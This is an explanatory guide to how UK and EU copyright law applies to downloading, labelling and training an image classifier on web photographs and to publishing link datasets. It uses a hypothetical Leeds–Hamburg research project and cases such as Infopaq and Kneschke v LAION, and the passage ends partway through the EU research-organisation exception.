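# Training image classifiers on web images under UK and EU copyright law, and releasing datasets as links

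## What copyright law touches when images are collected to train a classifier

Copyright gives the maker of a creative work control over certain uses of it, chiefly copying it and making it available to the public. An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into categories, and developers usually train it on thousands of photographs that other people took. Most of those photographs are in copyright, and much of the work of building a classifier legally counts as copying them. Whether developers may do this without the copyright owner's consent depends on exceptions, which are rules that permit particular uses. The UK and the EU recognise much the same rights in a photograph, but their exceptions for this kind of copying differ.

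A hypothetical university team in Leeds wants to train a classifier to recognise storm-damaged buildings. Together with a partner in Hamburg, it plans to use 200,000 photographs from news sites, picture agencies, council pages and personal blogs, but nobody has asked the photographers for permission. The Leeds team downloads the images, and the Hamburg partner, which has better computers, does most of the training. Some of the work runs on a rented server in the United States. Afterwards, the team wants to publish the dataset so that other researchers can check the results.

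### How a classifier learns from photographs

A computer processes a photograph as a grid of numbers. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for training classifiers, has three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. The classifier combines these with its weights, a very large set of internal numbers, to produce a probability that the building is damaged, say 0.3. A team member has already labelled this picture "damaged", so the correct answer is 1. The training software measures the difference and adjusts each weight very slightly in the direction that would have reduced it.

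Training then repeats this adjustment with more pictures. Suppose the team holds back 20,000 photographs for testing and uses the other 180,000 in batches of 100. One pass through the collection then takes 1,800 adjustments, and thirty passes would not be unusual. Training produces a file of weights, but the photographs remain on the team's disk, and most of the copyright problems start with that stored collection.

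### The two acts that need permission

The main UK statute is the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, or CDPA. Section 16 lists the acts reserved to the copyright owner, two of which matter here. The first is copying, which EU law calls *reproduction*. It is a broad concept that includes storing a work electronically and making a copy that disappears a moment later. Article 2 of the EU's *Directive 2001/29/EC*, or InfoSoc Directive, is just as broad and covers temporary copies and copies of part of a work.

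The other act is *communication to the public*, which includes putting a work online so that people can open it when and where they choose. In the German Federal Ministry of Justice's English translation, section 15 of the *Act on Copyright and Related Rights* (1965) defines the public as anyone without a personal relationship to the person exploiting the work or to the other recipients. Neither act requires payment.

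Cropping a picture down to the damaged roof probably doesn't take it outside copyright, because UK copyright covers any "substantial part" of a work. According to the UK Intellectual Property Office's *Copyright notice* on digital images, courts decide whether a part is substantial by asking whether it could count as the author's own intellectual creation, however small it is.

### What the team is copying

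A photograph is an artistic work under section 4 of the CDPA "irrespective of artistic quality", so a blurred phone picture of a fallen chimney qualifies as much as a press photograph does. It must be original, but the bar is low. According to Chambers' *Art and Cultural Property Law 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners, the UK requires some judgement in taking the picture, which even a snapshot of a famous building will show. Copyright normally lasts for the photographer's life plus 70 years under section 12, so it will have expired for hardly any pictures in a collection of recent storm photographs. It belongs at first to the photographer, or to the employer if taking the picture was part of the job, so the copyright in a surveyor's photograph of a cracked wall is likely to belong to the surveyor's firm.

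EU law requires member states to protect photographs that are their author's own intellectual creation, and allows them to protect other photographs as well. Germany does so in section 72 of its Act, which extends the rules for photographic works to simple photographs, with a term of 50 years that normally runs from release. The Hamburg partner therefore cannot avoid protection by arguing that a routine insurance picture shows no creativity. That argument is available in Leeds, but it is weak, and making it for 200,000 pictures one at a time would be impractical.

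Copyright also restricts taking stills from video. The CDPA's definition of a photograph excludes frames that are part of a film, but section 17 treats taking a still from a film as copying the film. If the team takes frames from drone footage of a flooded street, the relevant copyright belongs to the owner of the footage. The buildings are less of a problem, at least in the UK, where the Intellectual Property Office advises that people need no permission to photograph buildings on public display.

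A caption can be a literary work with its own copyright, sometimes with a different owner from the image. In the leading case, *Infopaq International A/S v Danske Dagblades Forening* (2009), the Danish media-monitoring company Infopaq had stored and printed eleven-word snippets of press articles, each made up of a search word and the five words on either side. The Court of Justice of the European Communities held that single words have no protection, but that copying eleven consecutive words can be reproduction in part if they express the author's own intellectual creation. It left the national court to decide whether these snippets did. Under that test, "Damaged house, Leeds" is surely safe to copy. A two-sentence agency caption describing the night of the storm may well not be, and a dataset with 200,000 captions could contain many like it.

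Finally, EU law gives the maker of a database, such as a picture agency's searchable archive, a right that does not depend on creativity. Under the German Act, the right arises where obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents took a substantial investment. For 15 years, the maker can then stop others from copying, distributing or publishing a substantial part. Repeatedly and systematically taking small parts can also infringe if it conflicts with the normal use of the database or unreasonably harms its maker. Collecting 200,000 photographs from 50,000 unrelated websites therefore raises little concern about this right, but collecting 40,000 from one agency's archive might.

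Germany's exceptions for text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of digital material to find patterns, trends and correlations, extend to copying from such a database. The UK has its own database right, set out in regulations of 1997. It is separate from copyright, so an exception that covers only copyright does not cover it. The team may also acquire a database right of its own if it puts enough effort into assembling and checking its collection, though this would give it no rights in the photographs.

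### From a list of addresses to a published dataset

The team first finds the web addresses of images. Recording an address does not copy the image. But the software finds addresses by loading web pages, and if it also saves the caption next to each image, the team is already copying text.

LAION, a German non-profit association, publishes a list of 5.85 billion image addresses with descriptions, and its work shows how these stages fit together. According to the Landgericht Hamburg in *Kneschke/LAION* (2024), LAION took addresses and descriptions from an existing American dataset and downloaded the pictures. It then ran software to check whether each description matched its picture, threw out the poor matches and put the addresses and descriptions of the rest into a new dataset.

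Downloading is the clearest case of reproduction in the pipeline, because each file saved to the Leeds disk is a copy of a complete work. Backing up the disk makes another set of copies, and so does sending the collection to Hamburg.

Resizing makes another copy of every picture. The UK has a right over adaptations, but section 21 of the CDPA confines it to literary, dramatic and musical works, so a shrunken photograph counts only as another copy. German law restricts the publication and exploitation of altered versions, but section 23(3) of the German Copyright Act exempts alterations made for purely technical reasons as part of permitted text and data mining. Making every picture 224 pixels wide seems a fair example.

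A label such as "roof lost" is the team's own work and needs nobody's consent. Showing the pictures on the labellers' screens, however, makes more temporary copies. If Leeds hires an outside labelling company, that company's servers will probably hold another full set. An open website where any volunteer can label pictures would show them to strangers over the internet, which looks like communication to the public as well as copying.

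Training then loads the pictures into memory, batch by batch. In Verfassungsblog's *Copyright, AI, and the Future of Internet Search before the CJEU* (2025), the legal scholar Philipp Hacker points out that a language model system must copy a text, at least briefly, before it can break the text up and turn it into numbers. He therefore rejects a version of the argument that a machine at this stage is only reading, which has never needed a licence. The purpose of the copying is irrelevant unless an exception makes it relevant. The same reasoning applies to pictures, since the software can't adjust any weights until the photograph is in memory. Calculating an error and changing the weights afterwards doesn't obviously copy anything further.

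Saving the finished model stores its weights but no image files. Whether those weights can count as a copy of the training images is a separate dispute.

Publication brings in the second right, because uploading the 200,000 image files for anyone to download communicates the photographs to the public. It also makes a new reproduction on the host's server. Many teams instead publish a link dataset, which contains the addresses and labels but no image files. Whether that is lawful depends on a separate line of cases about links. As a rough guide, the Intellectual Property Office considers that sharing a simple link to a picture its owner has posted publicly is usually unrestricted, but that copying the picture onto another website usually infringes copyright.

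Releasing a dataset as links does not undo the copying done to make it. LAION published only addresses and descriptions, but the photographer Robert Kneschke sued over the copy LAION had made when it downloaded one of his pictures to check it.

### Why a visible photograph is not a free one

A photographer who puts a picture on an open website has agreed, at most, to let people look at it, not to let them copy it. The Intellectual Property Office warns that the vast majority of images on the internet are likely to be in copyright, and that an image doesn't need a © symbol, year or name to be protected. Failing to find the owner doesn't end the copyright.

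The team can therefore use a picture only if its copyright has expired, the owner has given permission (a Creative Commons licence is enough if the team follows its terms), or an exception applies. Only the exceptions can cover all 200,000 pictures, since they come from all over the web.

An exception permits, on certain conditions, an act that the copyright owner could otherwise forbid. If the team fails to meet one of the conditions, the copy infringes copyright. An exception also covers only the acts it names, so permission to copy images for analysis does not include permission to put the copies online. EU law adds a general limit, the three-step test in Article 5(5) of the InfoSoc Directive. Under this test, an exception may apply only in certain special cases, and it must neither conflict with the normal exploitation of the work nor unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests.

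Public visibility helps to meet one condition of the exceptions for text and data mining. They generally require lawful access, meaning that the user is entitled to view the work. In Kneschke's case, a picture agency had placed a watermarked preview openly on its website, and the Landgericht Hamburg accepted that the file was lawfully accessible. The same reasoning would not have covered the clean version, which the agency supplied only to buyers of a licence. An image on an open web page can therefore meet the lawful access requirement, but the team must still meet the other conditions.

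### Temporary copies, and why the training folder is not one

Article 5(1) of the InfoSoc Directive exempts only certain temporary copies, though it may at first seem to cover the entire project. The exception exists because computers have to make copies in order to work, and it would be absurd to require a licence for every one. Section 28A of the CDPA is the UK version (Stickler and Hopkins, 2013, *Case Comment*).

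The conditions are strict, and the Court of Justice held in Infopaq that a copy must meet all of them. The copy must be temporary, and either transient or incidental. It must be an integral and essential part of a technological process. Its only purpose must be to let an intermediary pass a work across a network or to enable a lawful use, and it must have no economic significance of its own.

The facts of that case are a useful comparison because they resemble a training pipeline. Infopaq scanned newspaper pages, and software turned each scan into text and deleted the scan. The software then searched the text for keywords, saved the eleven-word snippets and deleted the text file. Finally, the company printed the snippets. The Court thought that the scans and text files might qualify as transient if the software deleted them automatically once they were no longer needed, but that the printout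 could not, because paper lasts until someone decides to throw it away. Deletion must not depend on the user's discretion, since the user may never delete the copy.

The Court relaxed its position a little when the same dispute came back to it. According to a summary of the second ruling by IPPT (2012), a case-law service, copying can still qualify even if it begins and ends the process and involves human intervention. But the copies must not generate profit beyond that from the lawful use itself, and they must not lead to a modification of the work. The second limit is hard to reconcile with a pipeline that crops and shrinks every picture.

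Web browsing is the standard example of copying that does pass. The UK Supreme Court referred a question about it to the Court of Justice in a case involving Meltwater, another media-monitoring company. The question, which SCL's *CJEU Judgment* reproduces, concerned a person who views a page without downloading or printing it, while the computer automatically copies it to the screen and cache. The Court held that those copies need no permission. The barristers' chambers 5RB note in their summary that it didn't matter if a reader left the page open for hours, because the screen copy disappears automatically when the reader moves on. The Leeds researchers can therefore look through news sites for storm pictures without needing permission for these copies, but saving the pictures falls outside the facts of that ruling.

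The team will save the images because it needs them for months of labelling and repeated training runs. Like the printout in Infopaq, these copies will last until someone decides to delete them, so they are not transient.

Using software that fetches each picture, uses it and then deletes it may not avoid copyright infringement. LAION made a similar argument to the Landgericht Hamburg, saying that its process had deleted the files automatically. The court was not persuaded, because LAION had not said how long it kept the files and had deliberately programmed their deletion. The court also found that the copies were not incidental, since LAION had set out to obtain the files to analyse them.

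The point about programming is hard to reconcile with the Infopaq ruling, which requires automatic deletion, because all automatic deletion has to be programmed by someone. The missing evidence on storage time and the finding that the download was a deliberate act of acquisition are both better reasons.

LAION won the case regardless, because the court found that Germany's research exception covered the download. The Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht announced in *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025) that it had dismissed the photographer's appeal. *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*, an entry in the law firm Hogan Lovells' case tracker, lists the dispute as pending at the German Federal Court of Justice. A team that relied only on downloading each image when needed and deleting it after use would be taking a real risk. This would also be impractical, because training on 180,000 pictures for thirty passes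 would require 5.4 million downloads.

The exception is more likely to cover the copies held in working memory during training, which the software overwrites within moments. But even these must serve a lawful use, meaning one that the owner has authorised or that the law does not restrict. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Infopaq II* (2012) suggests that the rule on extra profit may exclude temporary copies taken from an unlawful master copy. The Court did not rule on this commentator's reading, but it seems sensible to plan around it. If no exception covers the folder on the disk, the team shouldn't count on the memory copies being lawful either.

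### Which country's law governs which copy

Copyright is territorial rather than worldwide. Section 16 of the CDPA gives owners the exclusive right to do the listed acts "in the United Kingdom", and Article 8 of the InfoSoc Directive obliges each member state to provide remedies for infringing activity on its own territory. The law that applies therefore depends on where the copying happens, and the locations of the photographer's home and the project's headquarters are largely irrelevant. For this reason, the picture agency Getty Images abandoned its claim about training abroad in its London lawsuit against Stability AI.

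The storm project therefore has to consider each machine separately. UK law governs the copy made when Leeds downloads a photograph to a university disk, and German law governs the second copy made when the file arrives in Hamburg. An EU directive requires member states to pass their own laws, so the Hamburg partner must follow the German Act, which courts interpret in light of the directive.

If a researcher in Leeds uses a rented server in the United States to fetch images directly from the web, the stored copies are in the United States and US law governs them, even though the researcher is in the UK. US law has no equivalent of the UK or EU mining exceptions and relies on a general defence of fair use, which, as Hacker noted in July 2025, two lower courts had applied to AI training. If the researcher later downloads the files to a disk in Leeds, that makes a new copy in the UK, which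 needs a justification under UK law even if fair use covered the US copy.

UK and EU copyright law differ mostly in their exceptions. The basic rights match because the UK implemented the InfoSoc Directive in the CDPA while it was a member state. The Infopaq and Meltwater rulings from the same period still have authority in UK courts, though the higher courts can now depart from them.

The newer text and data mining exceptions are in EU Directive 2019/790, the DSM Directive. Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions. Article 4 covers anyone, including companies, unless the rightholder has opted out. The UK left the EU without implementing the Directive, so Leeds has to rely on section 29A of the CDPA, an older UK exception for non-commercial research. Leeds can't use Article 3 for copies on its own disks, even if it made them for Hamburg, and Hamburg can't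 use section 29A.

Publication is the hardest act to assign to a particular country, because people anywhere can access a file on the open web. Courts tend to look at which country's public the publisher is targeting. An English-language research dataset from a British and German team could plausibly be aimed at both countries and others.

The team can simplify this by keeping the copies on machines in one country. Either way, it would help to record where each set of files is stored. What follows applies to the current plan.

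| Step | Right touched | Governing law |
|---|---|---|
| Finding addresses (Leeds) | None in the photographs from the address alone; reproduction if the team saves captions; database right if it takes a substantial part of one archive | UK |
| Downloading to a Leeds disk | Reproduction of whole photographs; possibly database right | UK |
| Downloading straight to the rented server | Reproduction | US |
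| Resizing | Reproduction | Law of the country where the machine stands |
| Labelling | Reproduction, mostly temporary; communication to the public if strangers can view the pictures | UK for labellers in Leeds; elsewhere, the law of the place where the copies arise |
| Sending the collection to Hamburg | Reproduction | German, for the copy that arrives |
| Loading into memory | Temporary reproduction | German in Hamburg; US on the rented server |
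| Adjusting the weights | Probably none beyond the copies in memory | German in Hamburg; US on the rented server |
| Saving the model | Disputed: reproduction, if the weights count as a copy | Law of each country where someone stores the file |
| Publishing the image files | Reproduction on the host's server; communication to the public | Law of the host's location for the stored copy; UK, German and possibly other laws for the communication |
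| Publishing links only | No reproduction of the photographs; communication to the public in some cases | UK, German and possibly other laws, depending on the audience |

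## Using the UK exception for non-commercial research

UK law governs the copies on the Leeds disks, and the exception most likely to cover them is section 29A of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*. The *Copyright and Rights in Performances (Research, Education, Libraries and Archives) Regulations 2014* added this section to the Act. According to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the aim was to help researchers find patterns in large quantities of research text, but the wording also covers photographs.

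Under section 29A(1), a person who has lawful access to a work may copy it so that someone with lawful access can carry out "a computational analysis of anything recorded in the work". The analysis must be solely for non-commercial research, and the copy must come with a sufficient acknowledgement unless that would be impossible. Bristows' *The text and data mining copyright exception in the UK* (2023) calls the exception very narrow. It is narrow in the purposes it allows, but it doesn't limit quantity, so a project that meets the conditions can copy 200,000 photographs whole.

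### Lawful access

Most of the storm collection meets this condition because the pictures are on open web pages. A photograph behind a newspaper's paywall qualifies only if the researcher has a subscription. The exception doesn't entitle anyone to a free subscription, according to the Intellectual Property Office's guidance *Exceptions to copyright* (2014).

One person can make the copy and another can analyse it, but both need lawful access. A Leeds librarian could therefore download pictures for a doctoral student. But if only Leeds subscribes to an agency's archive, an analyst in Hamburg doesn't have lawful access to it, and section 29A(2) also forbids passing the copies on without the copyright owner's permission.

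Lawful access is harder to establish for reposted pictures, such as an agency's photograph of a collapsed chimney that a blogger has copied. The Leeds team can view the copy, but the owner never agreed to its publication there. Rosati (2025), in *Copyright Exceptions and Fair Use Defences for AI Training Done for “Research” and “Learning”*, argues that access is lawful only if the owner or the law authorised the publication. Section 29A refers to access to "the work" rather than to a particular copy, so lawful publication elsewhere is arguably enough. The UK government has suggested that a future exception could expressly rule out pirated copies, which implies that the present wording leaves some doubt. Singapore's exception protects people who didn't know that a copy was infringing, but section 29A has no such protection.

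Nobody can trace the origin of 200,000 pictures by hand, but the team can at least leave out sites that mostly repost other people's work. When the same photograph appears several times, the team can keep the original publisher's version.

### Is training a classifier "computational analysis"?

Section 29A doesn't define the term, and no UK court has decided whether it includes training. Eleonora Rosati, a professor of intellectual property law, noted in July 2025 that no court had yet applied the section. In March 2026 the UK government described Getty Images' case against Stability AI as the first UK ruling on copyright and AI training, but the court decided that case under other provisions. Getty has appealed, but the appeal will leave some questions open, as the title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* suggests.

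The ordinary meaning of the words favours the Leeds team. Training finds statistical regularities in how patterns of pixels go together with the label "damaged", which is hard to describe as anything but analysis by computer. It also fits the usual reason for mining exceptions, which is to let people extract unprotected information, such as facts and trends, faster than they could by reading or looking. For example, copyright in a photograph does not cover the fact that missing tiles leave dark, irregular patches on a roof.

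The UK government seems to agree, at least in part. Its proposal for a wider "data mining" exception expressly included training AI models, and it listed section 29A among the existing exceptions relevant to training. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, told the government that section 29A can be read as permitting some training, but not the whole life cycle of an AI system.

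Rosati takes the opposite view. She accepts that mining may be part of training, but argues that training also involves other acts that copyright restricts. One could add that analysis normally produces a finding about the material analysed, such as how many flood pictures appeared in old newspapers. A developer who trains a classifier mainly wants a tool that works on new pictures, and may never learn anything in particular about the ones used to train it.

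Singapore's law gives this side some support. Singapore Academy of Law's *Reform of the Computational Data Analysis Exception 2025* (2026) discusses two parts of the country's definition of computational data analysis: using a program to identify, extract and analyse information, and improving the functioning of a computer program. The second sounds much more like training, and the UK section has no equivalent. But legislators often add words to remove doubt, and Singapore's wording from 2021 is weak evidence of what the UK Parliament meant in 2014.

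On balance, the team's argument is stronger than Rosati's. She prepared her study at the request of IFPI, the record industry's international body, and her objections are most persuasive for systems that generate music to compete with the music used to train them. A storm classifier produces a probability, which nobody would buy instead of a photograph. Testing the classifier on the 20,000 held-back pictures is even easier to defend, because its only purpose is to measure how often the classifier is right.

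The team can strengthen its position by treating the project as an investigation. It might report which kinds of damage the classifier misses, or whether a classifier trained on British roofs also works on German ones. The project would be more vulnerable to Rosati's objection if it produced only model weights and no findings.

### Research as the sole purpose

Non-commercial research must be the sole purpose of the collection, so the exception doesn't apply if the team also collects the photographs to illustrate the university's fundraising brochures. If the team collects them purely for research and the press office later uses a few, the original copying stays lawful, but the later use infringes copyright under section 29A(2).

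The work must be research as well as non-commercial. Suppose a council wants a classifier to sort residents' photographs after every storm so it can send out repair crews. The council makes no money from this, but it would struggle to call the work research because it is building a public service. This seems to be a gap in the law. The UK government says some public bodies have raised concerns about infringing copyright when they use analytical AI tools for tasks in the public interest.

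Section 29A doesn't define research either. The word presumably has its everyday meaning of a systematic attempt to find something out, and the section doesn't require the research to be scientific. Comparing two training methods would count, as would studying how reliable aerial photographs are as evidence of damage.

### What "non-commercial" means

Section 29A is open to anyone doing non-commercial research, including individuals working at home, whereas the EU's research exception is limited to certain kinds of institution. A university cannot rely on section 29A if it is developing a product for sale.

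Rosati traces the non-commercial condition to Article 5(3)(a) of the InfoSoc Directive, which allowed member states to make exceptions for scientific research "to the extent justified by the non-commercial purpose". Recital 42 connects that purpose with the activity itself. She concludes that an institution's structure and sources of funding don't decide whether the purpose is non-commercial, and that a court should assess the reasons for the copying objectively. In practice, contracts, grant applications and emails will count for more than a researcher's description of the project.

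She also reads the exception as excluding research that is only indirectly or potentially commercial. Taken literally, this would exclude most applied science, because somebody might eventually make money from almost any useful finding. The statute uses the word "purpose", and a remote possibility of profit isn't normally a purpose. But no court has decided where the limit lies, so a team with a specific commercial plan shouldn't expect it to count as a remote possibility.

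A **PhD project** is the clearest case. A student at Leeds might train several classifiers to see whether they make more mistakes on slate roofs than on tiled ones, and write a thesis about it. Neither the student's stipend nor the hope of a well-paid job afterwards makes the research commercial. The exception would probably cover the student's copying of the images, if training counts as computational analysis.

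Whether a **university project with company funding** is non-commercial depends on what the company gets in return. If an insurer gives Leeds £150,000, but the university chooses the research questions and makes the results public, the research is still likely to be non-commercial. If the agreement also gives the insurer an exclusive licence to use the classifier for assessing claims, one purpose of the research is to supply a business with a tool. Relying on the university's academic purpose is then risky, because the exception requires non-commercial research to be the "sole purpose". A photographer's lawyer would want to see the contract first, so the team should settle its terms before downloading any images.

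A **later spin-out** is more difficult. Suppose the team finishes a genuine research project, and two years later a couple of its members start a company. Section 29A(1) depends on why someone made the copy, which a later change of plan can't alter. Section 29A(2) supports this reading because it treats a later use for another purpose as a separate infringement and doesn't withdraw protection from the original copying. The company therefore can't retrain its product on the old photographs without the owners' permission. But if the founders were already planning the company when they downloaded the pictures, the exception may never have applied.

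It is less clear whether the company can use the existing classifier, because section 29A(2) restricts the use of "the copy" and the classifier may not be a copy. RELX, which publishes academic journals and sells analytical tools, asked the government for guidance that anyone who wants to commercialise a model trained under the exception must first get a licence for the original works. The section doesn't expressly require this.

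A **start-up's research team** will usually fail the test, even if it publishes all its work, because the company is paying it to develop something it can sell. Giving the classifier away may not help. Rosati points to rulings in which the Court of Justice found a profit motive when a hotel, a pub and a rehabilitation centre showed broadcasts on their premises to attract customers. Those cases concerned communication to the public, but a free classifier that draws in customers for a paid service looks similar. In principle, a company could run a separate study with no commercial aim, but it would need good evidence, because a defendant relying on an exception normally has to prove that its conditions are met. The safer plan for most UK start-ups is to get licences or use pictures already under suitable open licences.

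### Crediting 200,000 photographers

Software can automate most of the acknowledgement that the last condition requires, even at this scale. Section 178 of the CDPA defines a sufficient acknowledgement as one that identifies the work by its title or another description, and identifies the author unless the work was published anonymously. Under section 29A, the acknowledgement must accompany the copy but doesn't have to appear in a journal article, so a spreadsheet stored with the images should be enough.

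As it downloads each picture, the software can record the page address, site name, caption, any credit line and the date in the spreadsheet. Many agencies also embed the photographer's name in the image file, where the software can read it. Resizing often removes this embedded information, so each picture needs an identification number that stays in the file name of every smaller version. A typical row might read: image 048213, "Roof damage after Friday's storm", J. Smith, followed by the newspaper and the page address.

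The software will not find every photographer's name. Suppose it finds names for 130,000 pictures but not for the other 70,000. At two minutes each, searching for the missing names by hand would take about 2,300 hours, well over a year of one person's working time. Section 29A excuses a missing acknowledgement where giving one would be impossible "for reasons of practicality or otherwise", which seems to apply here. Many of the 70,000 may also count as anonymous publications, in which case a description of the picture is enough.

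The excuse wouldn't extend to the other 130,000, whose names the software could save with almost no extra work. The condition applies to each copy, so missing credits for some images shouldn't stop the exception from covering the rest. The size of the collection doesn't excuse the team from crediting anyone, though. Saving the credits during the download is much easier than going back for them, since some pages will have changed or disappeared by then.

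### What a website's terms cannot forbid

Many websites have terms of use that prohibit scraping, the automated copying of pages. Section 29A(5) makes a contract term unenforceable to the extent that it would prevent or restrict copying that the section allows. If the Leeds team meets all the conditions, a newspaper can't successfully sue it for breaking a term against copying for data analysis. Section 29A also has no opt-out, so the exception applies even if a site has a notice reserving the right to mine it.

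The override covers only terms about making copies. A newspaper can still charge for a subscription and limit it to one named person, because those terms determine who has access. Rosati would give owners more control, arguing that the conditions on which an owner publishes a work also determine whether access to it is lawful. If those conditions could include "you may look at this page but not mine it", section 29A(5) would have almost no effect, since every site could turn its ban on copying into a condition of access. It makes more sense to let the owner decide who may see the work and the statute decide whether those people may copy it for research.

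Rules about how software may visit a site fall between these two kinds of term. The Intellectual Property Office accepts that publishers can take reasonable measures to keep their networks secure and stable, as long as these don't unreasonably restrict researchers' mining. In *Text and Data Mining (TDM)*, the University of Sheffield advises its researchers to respect limits on the speed and timing of downloads, as well as platforms' terms on using their material in generative AI. At a limit of one picture per second, Leeds could collect all 200,000 in under two and a half days. If a site with 5,000 relevant pictures allowed only ten downloads a day, collecting them would take more than a year, and the limit would be hard to justify as a security measure.

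### Technical blocks and databases

Section 29A(5) applies to contract terms, not software. If a picture agency encrypts its full-size images, the exception doesn't entitle the team to break the encryption, and doing so can be unlawful under another part of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*. Instead, section 296ZE lets a researcher complain to the Secretary of State if a technical measure prevents them from using an exception listed in Schedule 5A. The list includes sections 29 and 29A.

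Section 296ZE is unlikely to help with an online archive because it doesn't apply to works that the public can access on demand under agreed contractual terms, which is how most agencies supply their pictures. In practice, researchers can ask the agency for access or leave its pictures out.

Section 29A also does not cover database right, because it provides only that the copying "does not infringe copyright". According to Rosati, the government's abandoned 2022 plan for a wider mining exception would have covered databases too, which suggests that ministers knew about the problem.

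Regulation 20 of the 1997 database regulations allows a lawful user to extract a substantial part of a public database for non-commercial research, but only if this is fair dealing and the user indicates the source. If the team took 40,000 pictures from one agency, it might have to show that such a large extraction was fair. Spreading the collection over more sources would reduce this risk and would probably improve the classifier.

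### When fair dealing adds anything

An older exception, section 29 of the CDPA, allows fair dealing with a work for non-commercial research. It also requires a sufficient acknowledgement, and the 2014 regulations gave it the same protection against contract terms that would restrict it. The use doesn't have to involve computational analysis, but it must be fair.

The obstacle to using this exception is the requirement that copying be fair. The Intellectual Property Office describes section 29 as a way to copy limited extracts, and considers that copying a whole work wouldn't generally be fair. Training normally requires copying whole photographs, in this case 200,000 of them. The Office also tells researchers to consider the financial impact on the copyright owner.

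The team could reply that half a photograph is rarely much use and that its classifier doesn't compete with any photographer. The second point helps somewhat, because Rosati identifies competition with the owner's exploitation of the work as the most important factor in UK law. But some owners now sell permission to train. Getty Images told the government that it grants bespoke licences with defined AI rights, and such an agency could argue that free copying costs it a sale. If a court held that training wasn't computational analysis, section 29 would be a poor fallback.

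Section 29 is more useful for small tasks that support the project. A researcher might copy two paragraphs from a news report about the storm into a notebook, or print a few pictures to work out what should count as "minor damage". Section 29A is a poor fit for these tasks because they involve no computational analysis, but section 29 may well apply.

Section 29A doesn't contain the phrase "fair dealing". Rosati argues that fair dealing limits the section too, but if it did, Parliament would have had no need to create a separate exception in 2014. The three-step test could still influence how a court interprets section 29A, but training a research classifier that doesn't replace anyone's photographs is unlikely to fail that test.

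### The attempt to change the law

An exception that covered commercial mining would solve the start-up's problem. The UK government proposed one in 2022 but dropped the plan in 2023 for lack of support. It tried again with a consultation that ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025 and received 11,520 responses, and it reported the results on 18 March 2026.

| Option in the consultation | Effect on commercial mining | Share of respondents who preferred it |
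|---|---|---|
| 0: leave the law as it is | Needs a licence unless another exception applies | 10% |
| 1: strengthen copyright | Needs a licence in all cases | 81% |
| 2: broad exception | Allowed, with few or no restrictions | Lowest of the four |
| 3: exception with opt-out | Allowed unless the owner has reserved their rights | 3% |

The government initially preferred Option 3, which resembles the EU's general exception. Most responses came from rightholders and the creative industries, and many repeated or adapted template letters, so the percentages do not measure public opinion. They do show how much organised opposition there was and how few people were prepared to defend the compromise.

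Creators objected that copyright is supposed to depend on permission, and that an opt-out would force them to police the use of their own work. The Creators' Rights Alliance, whose members include photographers' organisations, said that opting out would be a significant burden for individuals and impossible for large volumes of work. A photographer might, for example, have 30,000 pictures spread across newspapers, agencies and other people's blogs. Creators also feared that AI systems would use their work to produce competing material, and that nobody would pay for a licence if the same pictures were available free.

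Developers argued that the UK was driving training abroad. OpenAI said companies needed legal certainty before investing billions of pounds. The Startup Coalition, which represents young British technology companies, said models would be trained on British material anyway and the UK would miss out on the economic benefit. Several large developers also opposed the opt-out, because they expected so many owners to use it that the exception would achieve little.

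Creators and developers were mainly arguing about generative AI, but options 2 and 3 would have applied to every kind of data mining. The creators' argument about competition is strong for image generators but much weaker for a classifier that recognises broken roofs. The developers' argument about investment also has little to do with a classifier that a small team can train in a few days.

In its March report, the UK government said that it no longer preferred an exception with an opt-out, and that it would not pursue the broad exception for now. It promised to gather more evidence and not to change copyright law until it was confident that the changes would work. Commercial mining therefore still has no exception of its own in the UK. The government also saw no need to narrow section 29A, since it didn't consider the existing exceptions a significant obstacle to licensing.

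The government left open the possibility of a new exception for research but did not commit to one. An exception for particular uses was the most popular alternative among respondents, who suggested science and research as one such use. The government outlined a version that would allow people to copy works to develop or use a model as an analytical tool, but not to generate content that competes with those works. The storm classifier would fit that description very well. Such an exception could also settle the argument about computational analysis, and might help with company-funded projects if it included commercial research. The Libraries and Archives Copyright Alliance asked for a similar exception covering public-private partnerships, peer review and accuracy checks. But the government called its outline illustrative and said it needed more evidence to assess the effects.

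There has been little visible progress since. In July 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported on the disbanding of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. On 27 August, the government replied to Phelan's *Protect creators' rights*, a petition for compulsory disclosure of training data, by repeating that it would not change copyright law unless it was confident the changes were workable. By October, the chair of the Commons culture committee, Caroline Dinenage, was still trying to find out which minister was in charge. In her letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she asked the government six questions about matters such as collective licensing and the labelling of AI-generated content, none of which concerned an exception for research.

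## Using the EU exception for research organisations

German law governs the copies on the Hamburg partner's machines, so Hamburg needs a different exception from Leeds. Article 3 of the DSM Directive requires every EU member state to let research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums, copy works for text and data mining. They must be mining for scientific research and have lawful access to the works. Germany implements this in section 60d of its Copyright Act.

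This exception is more generous than section 29A of the CDPA in several ways. It covers protected databases as well as copyright works, so Hamburg wouldn't have to show that taking 40,000 pictures from one agency's archive was fair, as Leeds might. Article 3 itself doesn't require anyone to credit the photographers. But only certain kinds of organisation qualify, so many people who could use section 29A can't use Article 3.

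### Who counts as a research organisation

Article 2(1) of the DSM Directive defines a research organisation as a university, a research institute or any other body whose main goal is scientific research, or teaching that also involves research. The body must also either work on a not-for-profit basis, put all its profits back into its research, or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. A public university qualifies easily, and the Directive's preamble mentions hospitals that carry out research.

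A small association with no campus can qualify too. *Robert Kneschke v LAION judgment of 10 December 2025* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that LAION did so as an "other institution". The photographer suing LAION had challenged almost everything about its status, including whether it was on the official register of associations when it copied his picture. He also pointed out that its constitution mentioned only promoting research, not conducting it. Neither Hamburg court that heard the case accepted that this disqualified LAION.

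A for-profit company doesn't qualify, however scientific its work is. A person working alone at home doesn't qualify under Article 3 either, but section 60d also covers individual researchers with non-commercial aims.

An organisation doesn't meet the definition, and so can't use Article 3, if a company has decisive influence over it and also gets preferential access to its results. The preamble describes this influence as control through the company's structural position, for example as a shareholder or member. It also provides for research organisations working with private partners and using their technology, so a partnership alone doesn't disqualify them.

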